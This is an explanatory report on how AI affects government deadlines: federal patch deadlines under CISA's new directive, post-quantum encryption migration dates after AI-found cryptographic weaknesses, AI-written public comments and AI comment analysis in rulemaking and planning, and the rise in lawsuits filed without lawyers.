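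The table allows 14 days to fix a catalogued flaw that yields total control if outsiders can't reach the system and attackers can't automate the attack. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a security company's guide, wrongly lists three days for every catalogued flaw that yields total control.

An agency has only three days to fix a flaw, even one that nobody has yet exploited, if the system is exposed, the attack can be automated and the attacker would gain total control. Under the 2021 directive, the two-week limit applied only after CISA had evidence of an attack, by which time an automated attack might have reached thousands of systems. Chris Butera, the CISA official in charge of cybersecurity, told reporters that defenders could not take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit "autonomously" and "en masse".

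Some limits became longer. Agencies used to have 30 days to fix a flaw rated "high" on an internet-facing system, and they now have 60 if the flaw meets none of the other three conditions. But they have at most 14 days to fix any catalogued flaw, and the old six-month allowance is gone.

A deadline can also change while an agency is working on a fix. If CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue, the agency may have 14 days instead of 60. An agency that can't patch quickly can take the exposed system off the public internet in the meantime, which may extend its deadline.

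### Why three days and not one?

Butera said that most agencies could not have met a 24-hour limit, so CISA did not set one, WIRED reported. CISA had discussed the shorter limits with a few agencies beforehand. The three-day limit is therefore based on a judgement about what agencies can do, and CISA did not present it as an estimate of how long attackers need.

To make the three-day deadline feasible, CISA let agencies postpone less urgent work. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) reports that at one large civilian agency, CISA found that only 1% of cases fell into the three-day group, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Even 1% can be a lot of work, since a hypothetical agency with 50,000 open cases would have 500 urgent ones. The urgent share may also be higher at agencies with more of their systems on the public internet.

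In some cases, an agency may disable the vulnerable software or take it off the internet within the three days instead of installing a patch, according to KSL's *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*. The agency can then meet the limit even when a patch is late or causes problems, provided it can do without the system for a while.

CISA's figures from 2021 give a rough idea of what the shorter limit can achieve. If an agency installs every patch exactly three days after disclosure, attackers will already have started using at least half of the flaws they ever exploit. If it waits 14 days, they will have started using between 50% and 75%. Cutting the limit from 14 days to three therefore lets the agency patch at most another quarter of exploited flaws before the first attack, and probably fewer.

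More importantly, shorter deadlines reduce the time agencies are exposed. If attacks begin on the day of disclosure, exposure falls from 14 days to three. Many agencies will avoid attack altogether, because the first attack rarely targets every vulnerable system. Automation weakens that protection by letting one attacker try many systems at once, which is a good reason to include automation among the four conditions.

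Some intruders will get in before a flaw is patched, so the directive requires agencies to look for them in the most serious cases. CISA warned that a patch closes the way in but does not usually remove someone who is already inside. Under the 2021 directive, an agency could patch on day 14 and report full compliance without checking whether anyone had broken in on day one.

Emily Long, who runs the cloud security company Edera, told WIRED that the directive "only tackles half the challenge". Long would put more effort into designing systems so that an intruder who gets into one part can't reach the rest. Edera has a commercial interest in the question, but the 2021 figures support the point. If attackers exploit many flaws on the first day, no patch deadline that agencies can meet will keep them all out.

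CERT-In, India's national computer security response team, had gone further in its May 2026 guidance, which includes a 12-hour limit. Butera considered even 24 hours too short for most American agencies. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck told CyberScoop that the American directive joined similar guidance from India and the United Kingdom. Guidance can include a goal that only the best-run organisations will reach, but CISA had to choose a limit for more than a hundred agencies, some short of money and expertise.

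### Can agencies patch that fast?

Organisations generally take far longer than three days to fix flaws. In a blog post about the directive, quoted by CyberScoop, Butera and Jonathan Spring, also of CISA, cited Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. It found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days, about three times the old two-week limit and fourteen times the new one.

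Federal directives don't bind most of those organisations, so the figures don't measure agencies' compliance. The percentage may also have fallen because the number of flaws grew beyond what staff could handle, even if nobody worked more slowly.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA and now works at runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and is "dubious" that so many agencies can meet them. Neil Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, points out that the limit is in calendar days. If a serious flaw becomes public on a Friday, most of the time to fix it falls on the weekend. Large organisations may also need a committee to approve changes to important systems, and a committee that meets weekly will often not meet before a three-day deadline.

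Agencies also need to work out which limit applies, and the time this takes counts against a deadline that can be as short as three days. CISA promised in its directive to provide answers to the directive's three questions for every numbered flaw, but VulnCheck found that CISA's data on automation and control covered only 45.8% of them. That would leave agencies to assess more than half by hand. VulnCheck sells this kind of data, but Carpenter also notes gaps and reports that few commercial tools could apply the new method when the directive came out.

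CISA gave agencies 180 days to prepare, so the new limits apply from December 7, 2026. Compliance can't be measured until then, and it will take some months more to learn whether Beardsley was right.

The same date applies to companies that provide cloud services to the government. They need certification from FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of these services. FedRAMP had planned to make new rules on flaws compulsory on June 1, 2027, with a grace period until January 1, 2028. Six days after CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) moved the start to December 7, 2026, and the end of the grace period to March 7, 2027. A service that doesn't follow the rules after that will lose its certification.

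FedRAMP's rules also address the missing data. Without evidence to the contrary, providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit. This will sometimes make providers hurry unnecessarily, but they can start work without waiting for an assessment. They also have some flexibility, similar to the option of disconnecting a system. For example, if they make a flaw unreachable from the internet, they may not need to fix it fully.

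Most certified services had been scanning for flaws once a month, which FedRAMP now considers insufficient. Under the 2019 directive, the time limit for fixing a flaw started when the flaw was detected. If a provider counted a three-day limit the same way but scanned only monthly, a flaw could remain open for more than a month without the provider missing the deadline.

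## Can the dates for replacing encryption keep up with AI codebreaking?

An agency can install a patch within days, but replacing the encryption in all its systems takes years, so governments announce deadlines far ahead. The main American and British deadlines fall between 2027 and 2035. Officials chose them to prepare for quantum computers, but in 2026 AI models began finding weaknesses in encryption. By December 5, 2026, US officials were urging a faster switch, but the official deadlines had not changed.

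### Why governments plan so far ahead

*Public-key cryptography* lets two computers that have never been in contact set up a secure connection. Its main uses are *key establishment*, which lets the computers agree on a secret key for scrambling their messages, and *digital signatures*, which prove who sent a message or made a piece of software. The most common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers would take far too long to solve. For RSA, the problem is splitting a huge number into its prime factors.

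A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could solve these problems. Nobody is known to have one yet. The White House budget director, Vought (2026), told federal agencies in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that one may arrive "in the coming decade". The replacement methods, called *post-quantum cryptography*, use different mathematics. In August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, released standards for three of them, including ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures.

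Encryption needs to be replaced before a quantum computer can break it, because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have the machine. NIST estimates that adopting the new methods across all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Adoption is slow partly because the new methods need more space. The smallest ML-DSA signature listed in slides by NIST's Regenscheid (2026) takes up 2,420 bytes, against 384 for a signature with 3,072-bit RSA, and the extra size can be a nuisance on a slow connection.

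Agencies must also find out where they use encryption, and many don't know. EconoTimes reports that government auditors examined 24 large agencies in 2026 and found that none had fully carried out three basic preparations. An early announcement gives agencies time to prepare and lets them replace equipment on its normal schedule.

### The current dates

President Trump set the main American dates in an executive order on June 22, 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). They apply to the civilian government's most valuable and sensitive systems. Vought gave agencies until 2035 for the rest. National security systems, such as classified and military networks, follow separate rules. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes those rules. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic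 research* (Martin, 2026) gives the first major date in the timetable of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

| Date | What should use post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|
| From January 1, 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems |
| By the end of 2030 | Key establishment in the most important US civilian systems |
| By the end of 2030 | The highest-priority systems in the UK |
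| By the end of 2031 | Signatures in the most important US civilian systems |
| By 2035 | All remaining US civilian systems |

After the June order, 2035 remains the American federal deadline for most systems, and only the most important ones have to move four or five years sooner. Some press reports make the change sound bigger than it was. Otto, for example, writes that the order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

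NIST will also "deprecate" the old methods after 2030, meaning that people may still use them but at some risk, and disallow them after 2035. These dates come from the final version of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), which NIST published in October 2026. The 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weaker versions after 2030, but the final report deprecates all key sizes then, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *NIST IR 8547 Final*.

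The June order gives two reasons for its dates: the arrival of quantum computers and the recording of data in the meantime. It doesn't mention AI.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether a replacement will come in time. Data are at risk if:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years replacement will take, and z is the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption.

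Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption takes 5 years, and the old encryption will be broken in 12. Since 10 + 5 is more than 12, some records are at risk. The hospital sends its last records under the old encryption at the end of year 5. They should stay secret until year 15, but anyone who saved a copy can read them from year 12. Records sent in the first two years are safe because their 10 years of secrecy end by year 12. If the hospital could finish the replacement in two years, no records would be at risk.

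Now suppose the break is only 8 years away. A record sent today must stay secret until year 10, so even replacing all the encryption overnight wouldn't protect it, or the records the hospital sent during the past two years. Hurrying still helps, because each month saved leaves one less month of records for a spy to read.

The inequality also gives the latest safe date for finishing the replacement, which is z − x years from now. If the break comes a year sooner, that date is a year earlier. If z is smaller than x, the safe date has already passed.

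By this test, the American dates look late for long-lived secrets even without AI. Suppose a codebreaking quantum computer arrives at the end of 2036, near the end of Vought's "coming decade". Secrets encrypted just before a switch at the end of 2030 would stay safe for six years, and those encrypted just before a switch at the end of 2035 for only one. For a switch at the end of 2030 to keep ten-year secrets safe, no such computer can arrive before the end of 2040.

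Signatures are less urgent in this respect. A spy gains little by recording a signature today, because a forgery is useful only if somebody still trusts the old method when it is made. That may be why the deadline for signatures is a year later.

Nobody knows z, and AI makes it harder to guess. Quantum computers take years to build, and outsiders can follow at least some of the progress, but a mathematical discovery may need no new machine. If an AI model found a fast way to break RSA on ordinary computers, z could fall from 12 to zero in a week. AI may also reduce y, for example by helping agencies find old encryption in their software, which Vought recommends doing with automated tools. But software can't replace the chips in a building's door locks, so y is unlikely to fall as suddenly as z.

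### What HAWK shows about long reviews

The replacement methods have to be secure too, so NIST invites cryptographers to attack candidates for several years before it approves any. One candidate, the digital signature method HAWK, had survived two years of expert review before Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack in 60 hours for about $100,000 in usage costs. Anthropic published the result on July 28, 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. HAWK's designers withdrew the method the next day, the trade site PostQuantum.com reported.

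The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Cutting a strength of 128 bits to 64, for example, makes the attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

Still, the attack on HAWK is a poor argument for shorter reviews. Reviews are meant to find weaknesses before deployment, and nobody had deployed HAWK. If NIST had approved it after one year, people might have been using it when the attack appeared. Humans have also broken candidates late in the process. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE on an ordinary computer, nearly five years after its designers submitted it.

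The HAWK case undermines the habit of treating years of review as a measure of safety. Two years of review could include only a few months of serious attempts by the few people with the right skills. A model's sixty hours of work would have fitted easily into those two years, and NIST could ask for such attacks before a round ends. Withstanding them would be good evidence of safety, though a better model might succeed a few months later.

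One success also doesn't show how often models succeed. HAWK would look like an unusually weak design if models had attacked fifty other candidates and broken none, whereas NIST would have to rethink the whole process if they had broken half.

### The lattice results of November 2026

ML-KEM and ML-DSA were a more worrying target, because governments had already chosen them as replacements. Both depend on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Certain problems about these grids, such as finding the point nearest to a given position, seem very hard even for quantum computers. The two standards use lattices with extra structure, which improves efficiency but may give attackers more to exploit.

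On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal version of Claude had found. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices, while the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. Rumours had circulated for two weeks before the papers came out, including a false one that somebody had broken RSA.

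Anthropic had shown the results to several outside cryptographers on November 16. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives their conclusion that the new attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It would take far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical, and would also need a large quantum computer.

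Doubling the size of the lattice roughly squares the work required by the earlier attacks. The work required by the new attack grows much more slowly, so larger lattices add less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. At the sizes in use, however, the new attack starts from such an enormous amount of work that the earlier ones still take less. The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects improvements in the near future, but doesn't know whether they will make the actual standards any easier to break.

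On December 3, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Britain's NCSC advised organisations to keep to the existing timelines, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026).

The Cryptography Incident Review Group advises agencies not to wait until the lattice question is settled, even though waiting might save them from replacing their encryption twice, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the methods in use today. It recommends picking the highest security level that each application can support, and designing systems so that their owners can quickly swap methods. It also encourages combining two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. Vought warns that such combinations are complicated and expensive to run.

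Designing systems so that their encryption can be replaced quickly may matter more than the exact deadline. In Mosca's terms, it reduces y, the time a migration takes, for every later replacement. An agency that can change methods in six months has much less to fear from a sudden discovery than one that needs five years, whichever meets the 2030 deadline.

### A secret discovery, and no new date

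Two days after the lattice papers appeared, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), warned that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some encryption in use today. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to new encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

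On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, though many people wrongly assumed that the warning was about lattices. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told reporters that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the published research. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

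Whitehouse wouldn't name the weak methods or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. This secrecy makes sense while people still depend on those methods, but it prevents outsiders from working out a new value for z. A bank therefore has to rely on the officials' judgment about whether 2030 is soon enough for its data.

The officials asked for faster work but did not change the dates. NIST told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and called for a review of earlier projections, so new dates may follow. Martin reports that the NCSC had not revised its timetable either, although Whitehouse insisted that the dates "aren't optional". The January 2027 date for national security purchases was set before the warning.

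The officials who know the details may believe that 2030 is still early enough. They may also doubt that agencies could go faster, much as CISA rejected a one-day patch deadline because most agencies would have missed it. Whatever their reasons, an agency that waits until December 2030 will still comply.

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their encryption several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. Under Vought's schedule, federal agencies will still be listing where they use encryption for part of that year. The companies' pace isn't a fair standard for a government, though, because both are young and have little old equipment.

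## What happens to public comment periods when AI writes the comments?

A comment period reserves time for people outside the agency, who may not know at first that it has proposed anything, whereas an agency controls most of the work of replacing its own encryption. AI can now write outsiders' objections in minutes, summarise them for officials, and draft the next proposal. It does much less to help a village find out about a proposal or agree on what to say.

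### Notice, comment and delay

Most new US federal rules must go through a comment period open to anyone. The agency must consider the comments it receives, and courts expect it to answer the significant ones when it publishes the final rule. Roughly, a comment is significant if it raises a point that could justify changing the rule. If the agency ignores such a point, a court can strike the rule down.

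The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs federal rulemaking, sets no minimum length for the comment period. A 1993 executive order called for at least 60 days in most cases. The Act does require a 30-day wait before most final rules take effect, and a 1996 law extends this to 60 days for major rules. The 30-day wait doesn't apply to a rule that lifts a restriction, so an agency can sometimes repeal a rule faster than it could make one.

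Comments seem to change rules. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies since 2016 and used language models to match them to the rules. Agencies had adopted wording from about 11% of the comments matched to modified provisions and 26% of those matched to entirely new ones. The agencies might have chosen some of that wording anyway, but the figures suggest that officials read at least some of the comments.

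In England, a council normally has to give the public 21 days to comment on a planning application, or 30 if the project needs an environmental assessment, and it can't decide the application until that period ends. The council also has its own deadline for deciding, usually eight weeks for a small application and 13 for a large one, and the applicant can appeal if the council misses it. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* points out that councils accept comments after the period ends, so the 21 days restrict the council much more than the objectors.

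Councils also consult on local plans, which decide where building may happen for years ahead. Regulations from 2012 required at least six weeks for comments on a finished draft. The government now expects councils to prepare and adopt a plan within 30 months. Quartermain's *Are we consulting with people?* counts three compulsory consultations under the new process, the first before the 30 months begin.

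### Objections for £45

Objector, a British website, started selling AI-written planning objections in late 2025. It analyses an application for valid grounds to object. A resident can then pay £45 for a set of letters, reports, videos and speeches, according to Out-Law News' *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use in objections*. At least one competitor offers something similar, and many people use ChatGPT instead.

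A planning consultant can charge thousands of pounds for a credible objection, according to Guildford Society's *Planning --- The War of the AI Tools?* Unlike developers, most of their neighbours can't afford that. Hannah George, who co-founded Objector, argues that the service helps residents write objections based on evidence. It checks for valid grounds free of charge before selling anything, which should also spare councils some objections that have none. George has a product to sell, but the point about access is a good one. A 21-day comment period is of little use to a resident who knows that lorries will have to reverse past a school gate but can't connect that to a planning policy.

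The same tools let one person produce more than a council can comfortably read. Longwall reports that one resident in the Midlands sent more than 500 emails, all apparently written by AI, objecting to a single application for new homes. The emails included a 160-page report, full of errors, on the applicant's 35-page transport statement. An officer who spent five minutes on each email would need over 40 hours to read them all, and the report would probably take longer than five minutes. Longwall doesn't name the council, so the account is hard to check.

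Another resident accidentally sent a council an entire conversation with ChatGPT. After getting a draft letter, the resident had asked whether to add anything, and ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage and community identity, none of which the resident had mentioned. An officer reading only the finished letter could not have told which concerns came from the resident. Councils consult neighbours partly to learn what they know about the place, so being unable to tell is a loss even if every argument in the letter is sound.

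### Has anyone measured an increase?

English councils have published hardly any figures on AI-written comments. Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* relays councils' reports of "increasing numbers" of them but gives no count. In Wales, Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, describes a growing "wave" of them at Newport City Council, also without a count. Geoff Keal, whose company runs the website that handles about 95% of England's planning applications, says AI-written objections are slowing councils down. He is well placed to hear complaints, but they don't show how many days a typical decision has been delayed.

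Some of the most alarming statements are predictions. Robbie Owen, a planning lawyer, told Out-Law News that AI could overload the examination of major infrastructure projects, where inspectors have six months to hear everybody. That is plausible, since inspectors can't extend that period just because submissions get longer. But Owen was raising a concern, and he had no count of submissions.

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) present the broadest collection of cases, with 84 surges in demand on public services that officials or other credible sources attributed to AI. These include surges in English local plan consultations. In Japan, the authorities blocked some submissions to an energy policy consultation by IP address. Schmitz and colleagues note that their method can't show how much of any surge AI caused.

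The United States has better data. Marcum and Paine (2026) calculate in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the federal comment website, Regulations.gov, published about 46,000 comments on rules a year from 2000 to 2007 and 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015. From 2016 to 2025 the average was 1.52 million a year. The first increase came long before AI chatbots, so a rising total is weak evidence that AI is writing the comments. A few bitterly contested proposals attract most comments.

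Even the comment totals were unreliable until recently. Anyone attaching a file to a comment could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and Regulations.gov added that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad tested this and report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026) that a count of 310 rose to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants that had really received about 164,000. In September 2026, the government removed the question asking how many people a comment represented.

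A case from southern California is often cited as proof that AI comments can defeat a rule. In June 2025 the region's air pollution board voted 7–5 against charging fees on new gas heaters, after a campaign sent it more than 20,000 emails through a platform that advertises its use of AI. The board's agenda items usually attract fewer than half a dozen comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished *Los Angeles Times* article, reports that staff asked some of the senders whether they had written the emails. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about them.

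The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the board's staff contacted roughly 175 people and never established that AI had written the emails. The five replies are too few to show much about the other 20,000 emails. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and the campaign's organiser claimed that almost 40 local governments opposed the plan. Any of these could have changed a vote. Sending comments in the name of people who never wrote them would be fraud whether or not AI was used.

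Legally, the number of comments hardly matters. Marcum and Paine note that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider volume, and English planners are supposed to give a good argument the same weight whether they read it once or a hundred times. Elected councillors may be less strict, and Duck (2026), in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*, warns developers that many objections can influence a planning committee even when the arguments are weak.

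### Sixteen minutes or sixty hours?

Officials have started using AI to process the comments. The best-documented tool in England is PlanAI, a language model that researchers at the University of Liverpool built with the joint planning service of Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire. In a trial in the winter of 2024–25, planning officers and PlanAI each summarised 320 responses to three draft planning documents, which took PlanAI 16 minutes.

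According to Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations*, officers in the trial spent over 60 hours logging and summarising the responses. Writing the summaries took 18.5 of those hours, and PlanAI did that part in 16 minutes. Reports of the trial give the officers' time as either about 18 hours or more than 60, depending on whether they count only the summary writing or the whole task.

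PlanAI therefore cut the time spent writing summaries by almost 99%. If logging took as long as before, the whole job fell from about 60 hours to 42, a saving of 30%. The Local Government Association's *Greater Cambridge Shared Planning* gives the saving as "over 60%", which matches neither figure. Even 30% may be too high, because officers still read every comment and presumably used to do some of that reading while writing the summaries.

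There is little evidence on how accurate PlanAI's summaries are. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning* reports that the project team saw no noticeable difference in quality between PlanAI's summaries and the officers', but it includes only five pairs of summaries and no accuracy score. PlanAI's versions are mostly longer and include details that the officers left out, such as one respondent's complaint about a new car park. In another pair, the officer's summary is about how little the document says on improving the local hospital's buildings, while PlanAI's lists five other criticisms and omits that one. The officers may have split the response by topic and recorded the rest elsewhere, but those two summaries would give a councillor very different ideas of what the respondent wanted.

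Since then the councils have added a useful check. The website summarises a comment as the person submits it, and they can correct the summary before it goes to the council. People who distrust the software can opt out, and about 5% of respondents did so in the latest consultation on the area's local plan. Low trust in AI tools had been the most common theme in the project's focus groups, according to Green, Lord and colleagues in *Public and Stakeholder Consultation on the use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*.

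The housing ministry, MHCLG, then paid £45,000 to test PlanAI with five more planning authorities: Greenwich, Hull, Milton Keynes, Tameside and the Liverpool City Region. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90%, but warns that this figure covers only one part of a longer process. Some authorities spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting data and rerunning the tool until the results were usable. At Greenwich, the tool linked some comments to the wrong policies.

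Even a partial saving matters. Greenwich, for example, had three months to process 3,000 comments and revise its plan. A typical local plan consultation in Greater Cambridge brings in about 9,500 comments, and processing them can take up to 450 officer days. At that rate, Greenwich's comments would take about 140 officer days, which is more than two people could manage in three months, even without revising the plan. Three weeks of preparing data would still use almost a quarter of the three months.

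The UK government has a similar tool, Consult, which sorts responses to national consultations by theme. Its first live test, in 2025, was on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. In the United States, Spangher and colleagues count at least seven federal agencies that report using AI to help analyse comments. Mike Silver, who spent more than 12 years at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), considers this one of the best uses of AI in rulemaking. A 2017 rule on payday loans drew over 1.4 million comments, and Silver recalls in *AI for Federal Rulemaking* that the bureau needed a large number of contractors to process them.

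### Rules drafted in twenty minutes

US agencies have also been using AI to write and repeal rules. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that President Trump had set up, promoted an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". According to documents that FedScoop obtained, the plan at the housing department was for the tool to recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each regulation. Lawyers would then review the advice and staff would decide. DOGE reported in a presentation that the tool had already completed decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks, and had written all of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's repeals.

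DOGE estimated that revoking one section of a regulation takes 36 hours of staff time without AI and 2.4 hours with it. Silver finds the 36-hour figure even harder to believe than the 2.4-hour one, because it supposedly covers the entire process, including the public comments. Silver helped write a CFPB rule on how lenders pay loan officers, which took seven lawyers and economists more than a year of nearly full-time work, or over 12,000 hours. Silver accepts that a much smaller team could repeal the rule, but even a twentieth of the effort would be about 600 hours.

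DOGE's average could be more accurate for trivial provisions, because an agency can delete a hundred of them with one set of paperwork. It can't be right for a contested rule, because the agency has to analyse costs, answer objections and explain why it changed its mind.

The Transportation Department had similar ambitions. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that AI should take a rule from idea to complete draft in 30 days, and that getting a draft out of the software shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, Undark (2026) reports. According to notes that ProPublica quotes, Zerzan didn't need "even a very good rule" and wanted "good enough". Nobody has shown that the department met these goals. How widely agencies used DOGE's software is unclear. The campaign group Public Citizen could not establish whether the housing department ever deployed SweetREX, a program that a DOGE associate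 wrote to help with deregulation.

Former federal officials warn that courts could overturn rules made with the help of AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. An agency must show that it reasoned through its decision and took the comments seriously. If software drafts the rule, sorts the comments and writes the replies, the agency may find that hard to prove.

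### How many days does the public need now?

One could argue that a 60-day comment period has become too long, because a resident with an AI tool can get the gist of a 400-page proposal and draft a reply in an afternoon.

But writing was often a small part of the work of commenting. For example, a town council might have 60 days to comment on a rule about water pipes. It learns of the proposal on day 10 and discusses it at its monthly meeting on day 25. An engineer then tests the town's pipes for three weeks, a clerk spends four days writing the comment, and the councillors approve it at their next meeting on day 55. If AI cuts the writing to an hour, the councillors still can't approve the comment until they meet on day 55.

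The hardest part of commenting on a project can be finding out about it. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, describes a data centre project in Palm Beach County, Florida, that officials placed on a list of routine business in December 2025. Residents noticed and objected, and the county's commissioners rejected the project 5–1 the following July after a meeting of more than 12 hours. It is impossible to tell how much of those seven months the residents needed, but a writing tool would not have helped them if they had missed the item in December.

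A shorter period would also push more people to let AI write the whole comment, and the results so far aren't encouraging. Spangher and colleagues asked language models how proposed rules should change and compared the answers with real comments. Only 18–30% of the AI feedback matched points that people had made. It was general and lacked the citations and personal experience found in people's comments. Feedback from most of the models also agreed with government commenters much more often than with labour unions, even when the researchers assigned the models a role. A resident who gives the software good local facts should get a better comment, but collecting those facts takes time.

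The comment period may now be too short for some people, because each proposal has its own period and nothing limits how many run at once. Zerzan told staff that his department was "flooding the zone". If a housing department publishes one proposal, a tenants' group with one lawyer has 60 days of that lawyer's time to spend on it. If the department uses AI to publish six on the same day, the lawyer has only ten days for each, even though each comment period is still 60 days long. An industry association with 20 lawyers and its own AI tools would find six proposals much easier to handle.

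In English planning, the length of the comment period may be the wrong thing to change, because the 21 days don't limit how many comments arrive or how long they are. Longwall suggests word limits and firm closing dates. A closing date would help officers plan their work, but one resident could still send 500 emails on day 20. A word limit would do more if it applied to each person's comments as a whole. The Planning Advisory Service already recommends 800 to 1,000 words for an AI-assisted comment on an application, which is ample space to raise concerns such as lorries and the school gate.

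Such limits work only if the council knows who is writing, and identity checks would keep some real people away. Schmitz and colleagues point out that governments can introduce obstacles like these quickly, but that they tend to deter poorer people and those less comfortable online. A California bill introduced in February 2026 would let public bodies ignore comments generated by AI. Nobody can reliably detect these comments, so officials might ignore a clumsy letter from a real person and answer a well-written one generated by AI.

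Faster drafting will also make the comment period look like the main obstacle to finishing a rule quickly. A 60-day comment period is 8% of a two-year rulemaking. If an agency could write its proposal in 30 days and finish the rule 30 days after comments closed, the comment period would be half the total, and shortening it would be an obvious way for officials in a hurry to save time.

Agencies can already skip the comment period under the Administrative Procedure Act if they have "good cause", which usually means an emergency or a trivial change. Silver notes that in 2025 the White House told agencies to use this exception to repeal rules that they consider plainly unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. Whether a rule is unlawful is often disputed, and under this policy the public may have no chance to comment on that question before the rule is repealed.

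## Can courts and agencies still answer within their deadlines?

An agency chooses when to propose a rule, but courts and records offices have to deal with whatever people send them, whenever it arrives, and records offices have to do so by a date fixed in law. Both have received many more filings or requests since AI chatbots became popular. AI has probably contributed, but nobody knows how much, and some of the offices that miss their deadlines have also lost much of their staff.

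### Lawsuits without lawyers

People can sue in American federal courts without a lawyer, which is called filing *pro se*. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, the plaintiff had no lawyer in 11.3% of cases. Afterwards the average was 16.9%, and in the last quarter of the data it was 22.3%.

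The share had hardly changed for fourteen years before it began rising by about three percentage points a year. One would expect a gradual rise like this if people were slowly taking up a new tool, but it doesn't prove that AI caused it. The rise was also uneven. It was steepest in civil rights cases and in a mixed category called "other statutory", while the share fell in immigration cases.

To look for AI more directly, Cohen-Sasson analysed 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from the two categories with the steepest rise. The study had no way of knowing which plaintiffs had used AI, so it scored each text on three features that are common in AI writing:

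- sentences of similar length
- words that chatbots use unusually often
- a varied vocabulary.

The study flagged a complaint if its text ranked, on average across the three features, above about three quarters of the others. Some people already wrote like this before 2022, so the study subtracted the share of older complaints that passed the same threshold. That left 13.9% of the complaints that plaintiffs had written freely and 4.3% of those on standard court forms. Stricter and looser thresholds gave between 10.3% and 15.4% for the free-form complaints.

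The three features also appear together much more often than they used to, which suggests a common source. The flagged share also rose along with ChatGPT's user numbers, but this is weaker evidence because almost anything that grew between 2023 and 2025 would show the same correlation.

Visible AI writing accounts for only part of the rise. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed about 4,200 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,400 after it, so the extra cases are about 35% of the new total. Yet only about 10% of the sampled complaints, counting forms, show signs of AI beyond the old baseline. Many people may ask a chatbot for advice and then write the complaint themselves, which the test would miss, or something besides AI may be leading more people to sue.

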